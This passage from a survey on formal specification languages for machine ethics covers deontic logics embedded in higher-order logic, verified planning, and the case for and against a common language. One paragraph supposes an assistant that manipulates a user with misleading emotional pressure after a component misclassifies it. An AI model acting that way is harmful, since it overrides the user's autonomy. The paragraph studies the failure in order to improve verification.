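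The frameworks here that state norms in a form people can read, with triggers, deadlines or explicit principles, don't include probabilities, and those that do include them mostly leave the content of norms to functions or a few fixed templates. None of the frameworks can fully represent a situation in which Carla also makes choices. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic covers several agents' beliefs about norms, but they leave simultaneous decisions to future work.

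| Framework | Environment | Agents | Objectives | Norms | Uncertainty | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shams and colleagues | Facts and timed actions | One | Goals with values | Duties and bans with triggers, deadlines and penalties | None | None |
| Berreby and colleagues | Facts and events | One, with aims | Weighted values or rights | Principles written as logical rules | None | None |
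| Kolker and colleagues (2025) | Decision process | One | Ranked moral theories, costs and goals | Bans, written as moral considerations | Outcomes and moral theories | None |
| Svegliato and colleagues | Decision process | One | Task reward | One principle, true or false of each policy | Outcomes | None |
| Nashed and colleagues | Decision process | One, plus the states and values of others | Task reward | One principle about effects on others | Outcomes and other agents' states | Others have interests but no choices |
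| Rosen and colleagues | Grid worlds | One | Task reward | Ranked norms, with content in functions | Outcomes | None |
| Sileno and Zurek | States and actions | One in the basic model | Value functions | Forbidden, permitted and obligatory actions | Optional, as part of a value | Individual and collective norms, in outline |

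## Higher-order logic as a common host for many ethical logics

The frameworks in the previous section start from a planning model and add entries for norms. Some logicians instead start from one very expressive logic, the *host logic*, and define the ethical logics inside it. Each such definition is an *embedding*. People writing specifications can then choose among the embedded logics and use the same reasoning programs for all of them.

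The usual host is classical higher-order logic (HOL), which goes back to Alonzo Church's theory of types. First-order logic can quantify over individuals such as people, as in "everyone with diabetes needs insulin". HOL can also quantify over properties and functions, as in "Hal has every property that Carla has". It also has a notation for functions, in which λ*x*. *x* + 1 is the function that adds one to its argument. Every expression has a type, such as "individual" or "function from individuals to truth values", and the types rule out paradoxes such as that of the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

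### Formulas as properties of worlds

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, define a modal logic in a few lines of HOL. In their embedding, a formula is a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. *R w v* means world *v* is accessible from world *w*.

| Modal logic | Definition in HOL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | λ*w*. ¬(φ *w*) | True at the worlds where φ is false |
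| φ → ψ | λ*w*. (φ *w* → ψ *w*) | True at the worlds where φ is false or ψ is true |
| □φ ("necessarily φ") | λ*w*. ∀*v*. (*R w v* → φ *v*) | True at *w* if φ is true at every world accessible from *w* |
| φ is valid | ∀*w*. φ *w* | True at every world |

These lines define the whole logic. A program can prove axiom K from these definitions, whereas a textbook would list it as an assumption.

To get standard deontic logic, we read □ as "it ought to be that", treat the accessible worlds as the ideal ones, and require every world to have at least one accessible world (∀*w*. ∃*v*. *R w v*), from which axiom D follows.

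Dyadic logics need a different relation. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, embed Lennart Åqvist's system E, in which *R w y* means that *w* is at least as good as *y*. "ψ is obligatory given φ" becomes

λ*x*. ∀*w*. ((φ *w* ∧ ∀*y*. (φ *y* → *R w y*)) → ψ *w*).

In words, ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. The embedding takes about 30 lines, including quantifiers. It is also *faithful*, meaning that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in HOL.

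The variable *x*, which stands for Hal's actual world, does not appear in the rest of the definition. Conditional duties are therefore the same in every world. No action can change them, so when Carla says "help yourself", her permission has to be part of the condition φ.

### Shallow and deep embeddings

The embeddings above are *shallow*, because each formula of the modal logic is a HOL function. Existing HOL software can reason with these functions directly, but they don't preserve the formula's wording. "Hal pays" and "it is not the case that Hal does not pay" are true at the same worlds, so they are the same function, and nobody can tell from it which one the hospital wrote. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, concede that shallow embeddings give up tools that work on a logic's syntax.

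A *deep* embedding treats formulas as data. It lists the ways to build a formula, as a grammar does, and a separate function computes whether a formula is true at a world. Researchers can then prove facts about the formulas themselves, such as how much longer a translation makes them, but these proofs usually need induction on the structure of formulas, which is hard to automate.

A logic can be embedded both ways. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) does this for propositional modal logic and proves by automated induction that the versions agree, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) does the same for a logic with quantifiers. For many of the other embedded logics, faithfulness has been proved only on paper. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre warn that a paper proof does not guarantee that the code has no bugs.

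### LogiKEy

Their framework, LogiKEy, arranges this work in layers.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Host logic | HOL | |
| Object logics | Embedded logics and combinations of them | System E |
| Domain theories | Rules and moral theories written in an object logic | Data protection rules |
| Applications | Particular cases | Must this company erase Peter's data? |

Because the layers are separate, logicians can work on the embeddings while lawyers or ethicists help write and check the rules. In *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2020), two computer scientists and a legal philosopher embed a logic of preferences and use it to express legal rules as conditional rankings of values, which need no numerical weights. For example, health security may outweigh freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and a voluntary shutdown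 has failed.

Most of this work uses Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, or program that checks proofs and helps people write them. Its Sledgehammer tool passes a conjecture to automated provers, and its Nitpick tool searches for a countermodel, a small situation in which the conjecture is false. As *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains, a small core program must accept every step of a proof, so a bug in the surrounding tools can cause an error message but not a false theorem.

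Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre tested the tools on a contrary-to-duty problem in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. A separate agreement requires it to keep data that it processes lawfully. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, the provers derived that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought to keep them, and an unrelated duty to kill Mary. In system E, Nitpick found a model of all the rules, which shows that they are consistent, and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary.

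The test in E does not check whether the company must erase Peter's data, which is what the company would ask. Under E's definition, the rules imply an unconditional duty to *keep* the data, because in the best worlds the company processes the data lawfully. The duty to erase holds only given the violation. A program must therefore select the facts to put into the condition before it can derive what to do. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out the same difficulty with factual detachment.

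### Gewirth's argument, checked by machine

The most ambitious moral theory in this line of work is Alan Gewirth's *Principle of Generic Consistency*. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves if they deny that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, the argument runs: I act for a purpose, so I consider that purpose good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me. I therefore claim a right to them, and every other agent must claim the same right on the same grounds.

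Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, needed to combine several logics to formalize this argument. For duties they used José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic deontic logic, which also has operators for necessity and possibility. Because the argument starts from "I", they added David Kaplan's logic of expressions whose reference depends on who is speaking. Each sentence thus became a function of a context, which determines the speaker, and a possible world. They also added quantifiers over individuals, purposes and properties.

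The theory has nine axioms, not counting those of the deontic logic. Nitpick found a model with one context, one individual and two worlds, so the axioms are consistent. However, a model with only one individual is a weak test of a theory about rights against other people. Isabelle then took under a second on an ordinary laptop to verify the proof that every agent has the right.

The work also uncovered premises that Gewirth had left implicit:

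- If I consider something necessarily good and it is possible, I ought to pursue it.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not possible.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be *possible*. Gewirth's argument relied on "ought implies can", which was too weak for the proof, although this version is closer to some of Gewirth's own wording.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the issues they fixed as minor, but at least two of these premises seem to raise more serious problems. Gewirth wanted to derive morality from premises that are not moral, but the first premise goes straight from what an agent considers good to what the agent ought to do. The premise about interference is also an equivalence, so if Hal's illness alone made his well-being impossible, it would follow that somebody was interfering with it. A right to non-interference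 then amounts to a duty that Hal's well-being be possible. This much larger right comes from an axiom that was supposed to explain the meaning of a word.

A reader can make these objections because the premises are stated explicitly. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has a short list of assumptions to dispute.

### Writing a norm once

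Steen and Fuenmayor (2022), in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning*, let the user postpone the choice of logic. LegalRuleML is a standard for exchanging legal rules that deliberately leaves open which logic interprets them, and TPTP is the standard input format for automated provers. Steen and Fuenmayor's *Normative Meta Form* connects the two. Hal's version of Chisholm's puzzle looks like this:

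```
tff(norm1, axiom, {$$obligation} @ ($true, ~take)).
tff(norm2, axiom, {$$obligation} @ (~take, ~pay)).
tff(norm3, axiom, {$$obligation} @ (take, pay)).
tff(fact1, axiom, take).
tff(target, logic, $$normative == [$$logic == $$aqvistE]).
```

Each norm has a condition and a content, and `~` means "not". The last line selects system E. Replacing `$$aqvistE` selects standard deontic logic or the logic of Carmo and Jones, and the norms stay the same. A program translates them as follows, where P means "permitted":

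| Norm | In standard deontic logic | In the dyadic logics |
|---|---|---|
| *B* is obligatory given *A* | *A* → O*B* | O(*B* given *A*) |
| *B* is permitted given *A* | *A* → P*B* | ¬O(¬*B* given *A*) |
| *B* is prohibited given *A* | *A* → O¬*B* | O(¬*B* given *A*) |
| *A* counts as *B* | *A* → *B* | *A* → *B* |

The same program then embeds the result in HOL, where any HOL prover can work on it.

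The translation loses some of the norms' content. A permission becomes the absence of a prohibition in all three logics, so Carla's explicit permission has no special status. "Counts as" becomes an ordinary "if". A norm can name its bearer in standard deontic logic, but not yet in the dyadic translations. The translation from LegalRuleML also drops exceptions and the relative strength of rules.

Formalizing a puzzle also means choosing whether a fact holds in every world or only in the actual one. Two people who agree on the norms and the logic can get different results if they choose differently. Steen and Fuenmayor report that the prover Leo-III finds the four statements of Chisholm's puzzle inconsistent in standard deontic logic, but Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto find the same version merely redundant, as Furbach and colleagues did with theirs. The likely explanation is that they differ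 in where they assume Hal takes the insulin. If he takes it in *every* world, then no ideal world exists in which he leaves it alone, which contradicts the ban on theft. There is no contradiction if he takes it only in the actual world.

### Many logics or one foundation

Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto defend the freedom to change logics against what they call "logical imperialism", the rigid adoption of one foundational logic for a large body of work. Some mathematical libraries, for example, define 1/0 as 0 because this simplifies proofs. It is then a theorem that *y*/0 is the same object for every *y*. Later users, including AI systems, may mistake this convention for a mathematical truth. A library of ethics built on axiom D could cause a similar problem, because its users would inherit the assumption that duties never conflict.

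A stronger alternative to their pluralism is a single foundation rich enough that nobody needs to change it. They treat Edward Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica* as the serious candidate. In this system, ordinary objects *exemplify* properties, while abstract objects can also *encode* them. Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective, although no such detective exists. Properties that necessarily apply to the same things can still differ, a distinction that shallow embeddings in HOL usually lose. If such a system is adequate for both mathematics and metaphysics, results from different fields can be combined without further work.

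Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto reply that the richness of Zalta's system is also a burden, because anyone who rejects one of its distinctive assumptions has to work against it. They add that the system is a theory about which foundation is correct, whereas LogiKEy is a method that leaves the choice of logic open to study. Their best evidence is that Kirchner embedded Zalta's system in HOL and found that a known paradox had returned to it unnoticed. The system has since been corrected, and this embedding is still the only way to check work in it by computer.

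One could object that this is still monism, with HOL as the one true logic. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto reply that they chose HOL for its expressive power and good software, and that other hosts would do. One of them has moved some of the embeddings to Lean, a different proof assistant. The objection probably matters little for machine ethics, because people who argue about Hal disagree about duties, and few of them would be persuaded by an objection to classical logic in the definitions.

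Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto also concede that large projects eventually have to commit to a foundation, and that a single classical one may suit industrial verification best. Verifying a hospital robot is closer to industrial verification than to metaphysics. Using several logics is helpful while the hospital is deciding what its rules mean, but the robot needs a single interpretation of them.

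HOL acts as one language when a theory uses a single combination of logics. Gewirth's theory, for example, has obligation, necessity, context and quantifiers in single formulas. But if one hospital uses system E and another uses Carmo and Jones's logic, their rules do not combine just because both can be encoded in Isabelle. Somebody has to state how an obligation in one relates to an obligation in the other and prove that the relation holds. Across different object logics, HOL is more a shared set of tools than a single language. This is still better than writing both sets of rules in Python, because the definitions fix what each "ought" means and we can compare them by proof.

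### When the search does not end

No program can settle every question in HOL. A user who asks whether a rule follows gets a proof, a countermodel or a timeout, and a timeout does not show whether the rule follows. For instance, Nitpick showed that the data protection rules were consistent by finding a model of them, since the provers' failure to find a contradiction was not enough to show this.

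Embedding a decidable logic in HOL need not make it undecidable. Formulas of propositional modal logic translate into a decidable fragment of HOL, and Isabelle passes such problems to specialised solvers. Logics that need infinite models are harder to test, because the model finder Nitpick searches only finite ones. For this reason, Nitpick gave no useful response on an embedding of a temporal stit logic. A combined logic of time and agency of the kind Rong and Ding propose might therefore be easy to write in HOL but hard to test there.

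Greater expressive power can also make proofs much shorter. The philosopher George Boolos described a valid argument with five simple premises whose shortest first-order proof, in the kind of calculus that automated provers use, has too many steps to write down in this universe. In HOL, provers can finish the proof in milliseconds, but only after a person has thought of one suitable definition and supplied it.

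Proving that an act is permitted also does not produce a plan. In the architecture that Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre describe, a separate planner suggests actions, and the ethical reasoner accepts or rejects them before the robot acts. If Hal's planner suggests only stealing the insulin, the reasoner can reject the theft, but it cannot suggest phoning Carla. Benzmüller et al. note that ethical agency requires adding a model of decision-making to the semantics of a deontic logic, and mention Horty's stit logic as a proposed starting point.

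### Planning models in the same proof assistant

Planning researchers have also been working in Isabelle/HOL, so the missing parts may be readily available. *Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) verified properties of two network protocols. One took about 260 lines and a couple of days, and the other about 1,060 lines and a couple of weeks. It notes that higher-order logic can easily express several reward structures at once. Later work covers the foundations of reinforcement learning (*Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, 2021) and methods for solving infinite-horizon Markov decision processes.

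*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler, 2024) verifies an algorithm for *factored* decision processes, which describe states by variables instead of listing them. The resulting program is executable, and experiments showed it to be practical. It uses an unverified linear programming solver, so a verified checker confirms the solver's answers.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) defines the temporal part of PDDL 2.1, partly because ambiguities in planning languages have led people to disagree about which plans are correct. It then derives a program that checks whether a plan solves a problem, and proves that the program follows the definition. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) verifies a planning method that uses solvers for propositional logic.

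We could connect such a model to system E by treating each policy as a world and letting *R* π π′ mean that the expected value of π is at least that of π′. With the earlier value of −10 for each death, Hal ought to take the insulin at once. Given that he lets the first hour pass, he ought to take it then. Given that Carla's risk of dying stays at or below 0.10, he also ought to wait an hour and then take it, which matches the answer from the constrained decision process. Treating complete histories as worlds would work less well, because the ranking would leave out the probabilities. With luck, nobody would die whether Hal took the insulin at once or waited, so the best histories include both choices.

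A full connection would take considerably more work. The duties in this construction all come from the objective, so a ban on theft that does not depend on expected value would need its own relation between policies. Someone would also have to prove that a PDDL fact such as "Hal has paid" and the corresponding deontic formula refer to the same thing, and that the planner's action descriptions generate the decision process in which the duties are evaluated. The provers would have to handle sums of probabilities, and Nitpick may be less useful there because the real numbers are infinite. LogiKEy's architecture avoids this work by keeping the planner separate.

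A checker would probably be easier to verify than a planner. An ordinary planner could propose a policy, and a verified program could confirm that the policy works and obeys the norms, much as Schäffeler's checker confirms the linear programming solver's answers. Checking one policy would not be enough for a rule such as "do not steal unless there is no other way to stay alive", because the exception applies only if *every* plan without theft fails. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses this kind of claim for temporal planning. For Hal, who might survive by waiting, the rule would first have to specify how small a chance of survival counts as "no other way".

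## The case for and against a single language

No formalism yet covers all six ingredients, but whether researchers should try to build one is a separate question. The main reasons to try are practical, since a common language would make it easier to compare systems and prove things about them.

### Comparing systems

The argument from comparison has three premises:

1. To find out which of two systems reasons better about ethics, researchers must give both the same problems.
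2. A program can work only on problems stated in a language it can read.
3. Existing systems read different languages.

So researchers cannot compare the systems until they share a language.

According to the University of Manchester's *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* (2026), researchers have tested most systems on only one or two simple problems. Examples include whether to give a girl flowers, whether to bake someone a cake or kill them, and collisions between autonomous cars. Success on the cake problem is no evidence that a system can handle the collisions.

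In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan review earlier attempts to build test problems for machine ethics. In 2018 a group that included two of them crowd-sourced a small set of dilemmas, which is no longer readily available. It was published in unstructured prose, which the usual kind of program could not use directly. Other researchers have since produced dilemmas for a robot that cares for elderly people, fifteen text adventure games with moral annotations, and a simulation of energy distribution. Dennis and her co-authors know of no team that uses another team's set. The Manchester document proposes a remedy small enough for a student project: a standard template for ethical problems, a database, and a representative sample of problems from the literature. Running existing systems on the problems is optional.

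However, giving two systems the same problem isn't enough if they answer different questions about it. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between judging the moral qualities of an option, comparing options, and choosing one. It also matters who will act, because the right action for a person may be wrong for a machine. In the insulin case, the machine only advises Hal, who would break into the house himself. Many of these problems have no agreed answer, so Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should allow a range of acceptable outcomes and perhaps assess the system's reasons. A common language would need a place for all of this, not just for a goal as in a PDDL problem file.

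Dennis and colleagues want scenarios that researchers can convert into utilities, virtues, duties, causes and intentions. One very rich language could express all of these, but it may not be necessary, because a plain description of the facts with a separate translator for each system might also work. However, each translator would have to fill gaps in the description, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon did when they added the chemist's opening hours. If two teams fill the gaps differently, their systems are again solving different problems.

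### What PDDL made possible, and what it cost

Planning researchers adopted a common language in 1998. In the original manual, *Pddl*, Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) hoped to encourage experimental comparison and standard sets of problems "all in comparable notations".

McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, reports that only five systems took part in the first competition and that all of them solved problems in the STRIPS framework, with slight extensions. An attempt to include other kinds of planning failed for technical and organisational reasons. According to the planning conference ICAPS, in *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, there was no clear winner. But the organisers released the problems, solutions and scoring procedures, so anyone could repeat the comparison. The next competition, in 2000, attracted 15 competitors, according to ICAPS.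 Researchers eventually expected anyone with a new planner to test it against the leading ones from the competition.

The common language also had drawbacks. The 1998 version could not express durations, effects that depend on time, or continuous use of a resource such as fuel. A duty to pay within seven days would have needed a makeshift clock. The language was also cut back to fit the available software. Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* notes that the 2000 specification was much smaller than the first and closer to what most planners supported. The first version had included rules for deriving some facts from others, but no competition problem used them until a later version reintroduced them in 2004.

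For the 2002 competition, the organisers instead let the language express problems that the planners of the day could not solve. Fox and Long (2011) acknowledged this in *PDDL2.1*, which added time and numbers. Boddy (2011), in *Imperfect Match*, replied that the language still only partly captured real planning problems, because its designers had deliberately stayed close to classical planning. Geffner (2011), in *PDDL 2.1*, focused on the balance between what a language can express and what planners can compute.

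The precedent is encouraging, but a gap in a common language would probably do more damage in ethics. An engineer will soon notice if a language cannot express how long a delivery takes. But if the first common language for ethics had rewards and no explicit permissions, the benchmarks would not include explicit permissions either, and a system that handled them well would score no better than one that ignored them. The gap could last for years because it would not show up in anyone's results.

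PDDL has a partial remedy worth copying. Each file lists the features it uses, as in `(:requirements :strips :disjunctive-preconditions)`, so a planner that doesn't support one of them can reject the file. A language for machine ethics could have a small core and optional features for permissions, contrary-to-duty obligations or several agents. Most systems would then support only part of the language, but everyone could see which part.

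### Guarantees about a whole system

A different argument for a common language starts from proof:

1. A proof that a system is safe shows that a model of the system and its surroundings satisfies some requirement.
2. The model and the requirement must refer to the same things.
3. Moral requirements refer to such things as consent, promises and debts, which engineers' models usually leave out.

So the people who write the world model and the people who write the moral requirements need common terms.

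David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues built their 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" on the first two premises. In it, a *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to that world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan included a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs.

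The argument is sound, but common terms do not require a common notation. Verification tools often take the description of the system in one language and the requirement in another. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe a robot that may step in when a person walks towards danger. An agent program ranked the robot's possible tasks by Asimov's three laws, and a model checker tried every combination of rankings for two or three tasks. The model checker confirmed that the program chose a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. The program and the requirement were in different languages, but "breaks the third law" had to mean the same thing in both.

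Even a perfect common language could still be used to describe a situation incorrectly. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that can either use misleading emotional pressure or present the facts and leave the decision to the user. The program ranks the second option higher because the first violates the user's autonomy. However, the program does not take the conversation itself as input, so another component has to convert it into yes-or-no facts. If that component misclassifies the pressure as honest advice, the assistant will manipulate the user even though the proof is correct.

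### The price of expressive power

The best-known objection to a single language is that it would be either too weak to state the problems of ethics or too slow to use. A language that covers all of ethics must be very expressive, but problems stated in more expressive languages can take more computation to solve, and a machine has to decide in time to act.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) collects many results that support the second step. One is Ronald Fagin's 1974 theorem about a logic that can state "there is a relation such that…" as well as "there is an object such that…". This logic can express exactly those properties of finite structures that belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Adding "there is a relation" to a language therefore lets people pose problems that are probably intractable.

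A simpler example is an agent that wants the best outcome and can learn the value of any plan by asking an infallible oracle.

| What the agent chooses | Plans to compare with *n* actions | With 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One action | *n* | 10 |
| A set of one or two actions | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 55 |
| A set of any size | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |
| A sequence of any length without repeats | about 2.718 × *n*! | 9,864,100 |

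The last two rows grow quickly because Stenseke lets every combination of actions have its own independent value. If the value of a set were always the sum of the values of its actions, the agent could include each action with a positive value, which takes ten checks. Allowing independent values requires more computation, but it lets the agent represent two drugs that each help a patient but together kill the patient, which a sum cannot do.

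Logics of obligation show the same trade-off. Stenseke reports that a defeasible logic by Guido Governatori and colleagues is tractable and can distinguish an explicit permission from the mere absence of a prohibition. However, it can apply obligation and permission only to basic statements and their negations. Input/output logic is more expressive, but its decision problems are NP-hard or coNP-hard. With several agents and unrestricted groups, no general method can answer some questions.

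Stenseke assumes that P ≠ NP. None of the results above relies on the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. But Stenseke also uses "intractable" to mean that running time grows exponentially or faster. P ≠ NP alone does not show this for NP-complete problems, because it rules out solving them in polynomial time, but their running time could still grow more slowly than exponentially.

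This objection has two good replies. The first is that the difficulty usually comes from the question rather than the language. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether any rota satisfies all its rules on safety, fairness and consent. Writing the three sets of rules in three languages does not make this easier to answer. It may seem easier, but only because no program can then be given the whole question.

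The second reply is that these are worst cases. Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible concerns machines that must always find the exact best answer. Stenseke also accepts that hard problems are harmless when they are small, and that engineers usefully verify programs with a logic whose worst cases take exponential time. Some relevant questions are also easy. For several standard modal logics, checking whether a formula is true in every model is PSPACE-complete, but checking it in one given model takes time proportional to the size of the problem. An expressive language is therefore reasonable if a program can tell when a specification stays within an easy part of it. This is another reason to make writers declare the features they use.

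A rule can also be hard to apply even when it takes little time to compute. Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule under which an agent checks each action against everyone's preferences. With two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, this takes 80 billion checks, which a computer can manage. Finding out what eight billion people prefer is much harder, and no choice of formal language makes it easier.

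Stenseke also mentions a more sceptical argument based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. The argument concludes, by analogy, that no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral words mean. This analogy seems weak, because if two hospitals define "consent" differently, a program may still be able to apply either definition in every case. The disagreement is a reason to record which definition the specification uses.

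### No notation is neutral

Another objection is that every formalism makes some moral views impossible to state, so a standard language would impose its designers' views on everyone else.

Dennis and Fisher, for example, define an ethical policy as a set of principles with a *total order*, which means that for any two principles, violating one is either worse than violating the other or exactly as bad. Someone who thinks that breaking a promise and betraying a confidence are not comparable cannot express that view in such a policy. The closest available statement is that they are equally bad, but then any slight additional wrong on one side makes that side worse, which may not be true if they are incomparable. Kolker and colleagues' assumption that moral worth is additive similarly makes some views about fairness harder to state.

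Drechsler and Plump try to avoid imposing a view by letting each institution set its own priorities. Their program gives protection of life a priority of 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. It compares two actions at the highest priority where they violate different numbers of properties. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth, because the truth would endanger a life, and it does this without a written exception for lying. It can also report that the lie was a violation. When two actions tie at every level, it reports that the specification does not decide between them.

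But each property is only a yes-or-no fact. Suppose one action endangers a thousand people, while another endangers one person and reveals private information. Both violate the property for life once, so the program compares them on lower-priority properties and selects the action that endangers a thousand. Changing the priorities would not sensibly fix this, because the program has no information about how many people are in danger. Somebody would first have to add a property such as "endangers many people". The example specification also makes non-discrimination a strict rule but not the protection of life, so the program would endanger a life to avoid discriminating. Drechsler and Plump stress that their ordering is only an illustration, and an institution can easily change it.

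A defender of a common language can reply that some notations are more neutral than others. A *partial order* lets a writer declare that one principle outranks another, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable. Every total order is also a partial order, so people who want a total order can still use one. This is a good reply, but the specification must then also state what the machine should do when its options are incomparable.

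This reply strengthens the previous objection, however. A language becomes more neutral by assuming less about how values combine, but solvers are fast largely because they rely on such assumptions, so the designers of a common language cannot fully answer both objections.

### Several logics, loosely connected

Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) argue in *NAEL* that ethics is social, contextual and normative, and that no single simple logical formalism can cover all of this. Their claim does not rule out a single complicated one.

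Lerma and Peñaloza's system uses three logics. A deontic logic represents obligations and permissions. *Standpoint logic* represents what is true from each agent's perspective. *Subjective logic* represents an agent's opinion of a statement as three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, that add up to 1. Fully combining the three logics could make the result undecidable, so they propose loose links called *e-connections*. Reasoning happens separately in each logic, and the links carry possible worlds and their properties between the logics, perhaps with some loss of information.

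In one example, an agent distributes water during a drought to two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. One norm requires it to give water to any community that had none the day before. The first plan gives the communities 70% and 30% of the water and the sanctuary none, while the second gives each community 40% and the sanctuary 20%. The agent compares the plans by *expected free energy*, roughly a measure of how badly the world is likely to fit everyone's predictions. It chooses the second plan if that plan scores lower, even if doing so conflicts with short-term obligations.

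But elsewhere in the paper, the ethical layer removes actions that violate its principles before the agent compares scores, so it is unclear whether an obligation rules out a plan or can be outweighed. Lerma and Peñaloza also suggest that if the data from a community are very uncertain, the agent may reduce that community's ethical priority. A village could then get less water because its sensors are broken. Both problems lie in the connections between the logics, so someone who checked each logic separately would miss them. Using several logics may well be right, but the links between them need as much care as the logics themselves.

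### Separate languages with proved translations

One compromise is to let people write in different languages and prove that the translations between them are correct. *Institution theory*, which Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed from the 1980s, provides a general way to define a correct translation. An *institution* is a logic described by its possible vocabularies, the sentences each vocabulary allows, the models that interpret each vocabulary, and a relation ⊨ that determines which sentences are true in which models. Renaming or extending the vocabulary must not change what is true.

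One common kind of translation between institutions has two parts that run in opposite directions. A function α turns each sentence of the source language into a sentence of the target language. A function β turns each target model back into a source model. For every target model *M* and source sentence φ, they must satisfy

*M* ⊨ α(φ) if and only if β(*M*) ⊨ φ.

Suppose a hospital writes its rules with two basic statements, "Hal took the insulin" and "Hal paid". Its robot instead keeps the three-valued record of Hal's debt from Section 2.

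| Robot's record *M* | Hospital's description β(*M*) |
|---|---|
| No theft | Hal did not take it and did not pay |
| Theft unpaid | Hal took it and did not pay |
| Theft repaid | Hal took it and paid |

The function α translates "Hal took the insulin" as "the record is not 'no theft'", and "Hal paid" as "the record is 'theft repaid'". The condition then holds for every sentence built from the two statements.

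The translation still fails because no record matches the case where Hal pays without taking anything. In the robot's model, "if Hal paid, he took the insulin" is always true, although it doesn't follow from anything the hospital wrote. In Chisholm's puzzle, Hal ought not to pay if he has taken nothing. The robot's model cannot represent a violation of that norm, so a checker would report that the robot always complies.

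To rule this out, a translation also needs every source model to be β(*M*) for some target model *M*. A conclusion then follows in the source language exactly when its translation follows in the target language, because if the conclusion failed in some source model of the rules, its translation would fail in a matching target model. People can then use the target language's provers without writing in that language. In the example, the robot needs a fourth record, "paid without theft", and α has to change to match. It now translates "Hal took the insulin" as "the record is 'theft unpaid' or 'theft repaid'", and "Hal paid" as "the record is 'theft repaid' or 'paid without theft'".

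The Distributed Ontology, Model and Specification Language (DOL), a standard that the Object Management Group published in 2018, takes this approach. Each part of a specification stays in its own language, and DOL provides a way to state how the parts are related, for example that one is a translation of another or that everything provable in one also holds in another. The tool Hets can read such specifications and pass the parts to suitable provers. An ethical specification could similarly describe its actions in a planning language and its norms in a deontic logic.

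Somebody still has to define each translation and prove it correct. Connecting eight languages directly in both directions would take 56 translations, but connecting each to one central language would take only 16. The middle course of translating between separate languages therefore tends to bring back a common language, although only specialists would need to read it.

The condition on α and β also covers only truth. It doesn't guarantee that a translation is short, that programs can reason with it quickly, or that it preserves the ranking of policies. If the writer intends a logic of obligation to permit the policies that a decision process ranks highest, that needs a further proof.

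### Who writes the specification

Many researchers hope that the people affected can approve a specification before anyone uses it. Dennis and Fisher describe a case from their own work that shows why approval is not enough. They specified a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect and could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. There was a fire in the dark, and people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on counted −1 because it used electricity, and people being safe counted +10.

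The home would not evacuate people because the lights had a negative value and were a means to getting them out, and the doctrine of double effect forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Every line of the specification looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem, as they did. In the simplified version they publish, the lights also break another clause, because the specification lists "lights on" as an *intended* effect with a negative value. The developers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of having the lights on, so that it is no longer a means to anything.

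They therefore recommend checking that the program follows its ethical theory correctly and that the rules give the right answer in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating in a fire. A hospital committee could write such scenarios without knowing any logic.

Scenarios could also help when a language model translates rules from English. A parser can detect an invalid formula, but not a valid one with the wrong meaning. For example, both readings of the drone's rule 4 in Section 5 are valid formulas. A developer could request several independent translations and have a solver search for a case where they disagree. The committee would then only have to answer a question such as "It is 36°C and nobody is nearby. Should the drone sound the alarm?" This method would not reveal a mistake that all the translations shared.

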